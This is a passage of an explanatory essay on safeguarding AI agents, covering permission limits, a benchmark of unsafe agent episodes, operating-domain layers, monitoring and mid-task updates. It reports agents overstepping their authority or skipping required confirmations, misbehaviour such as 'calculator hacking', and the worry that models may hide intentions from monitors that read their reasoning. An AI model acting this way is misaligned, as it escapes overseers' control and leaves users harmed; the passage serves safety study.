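Limiting which actions an agent may take doesn't prevent harm from what it says, such as wrong advice about medication. It also doesn't separate legitimate uses of a permitted action from harmful ones, since a customer who has moved house and a thief both want to change a delivery address. Permissions that are safe alone can also be dangerous together. An agent allowed to read private files and send emails can leak the files.

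*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) gives some idea of how much unsafe behaviour permissions could prevent. It analyses 170 test episodes in which agents based on 12 models did something unsafe. In 79 of them (46.5 per cent), the agent overstepped its authority or skipped a required confirmation. Even a perfect system of permissions and confirmations might therefore not have prevented the other 91. The episodes come from generated scenarios, so the proportions could be quite different in real use.

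Anthropic is developing the Model Hardware Standard, a common format that lets AI agents operate laboratory devices such as microscopes and robotic arms. For each device, the software produces a file that lists what the agent can measure, what it can adjust, and which safety limits will be enforced. When researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech tried the standard with protein samples, foam in the samples caused errors, and they had to guide Claude to recognise that the problem was physical and not a software bug. An agent can misdiagnose a problem in this way even when every device stays within its limits.

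Some limits depend on the situation as well as the action. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes an ODD layer for agents that covers what is legitimate as well as what is physically possible. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital rules may forbid it at certain hours. The layer blocks any part of a plan that would leave the ODD, and triggers a minimal risk condition if the agent leaves it anyway. The layer needs a correct estimate of the current situation, so a false belief about internet access would defeat it too. The paper describes guarantees under changing conditions as an open problem.

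Many software agents also have no clear minimal risk condition. Stopping is safe for an agent that only reads documents. But if an agent is moving customer records between two databases and stops after deleting the originals but before checking the copies, it may leave the company worse off than if it had continued. Developers need to arrange such work in reversible steps, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

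### Monitoring and updating

Developers can't anticipate every use of a system, so they also monitor it in use and correct it. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of misbehaviour in a typical category varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, which is a good reason to monitor continuously. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation, but a measurement from the week of release can still be out of date a few months later.

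False alarms are also a problem here. At the real rate of calculator hacking, if a monitor caught 95 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of normal replies, only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The graders for misalignment also read the model's written reasoning, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

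Even accurate monitoring may detect an agent's harmful actions too late to prevent them. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but the company found them on 24 July, after it started looking. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The malicious package was online for just an hour. Monitoring can prevent this kind of harm only if it runs during the task and can interrupt it.

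Updates create another difficulty for long-running agents. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes releases that reach agents partway through a task. The new version then starts with the old one's plan, notes and half-finished changes. Developers may have tested both versions thoroughly without ever testing the new one on a task the old one began.
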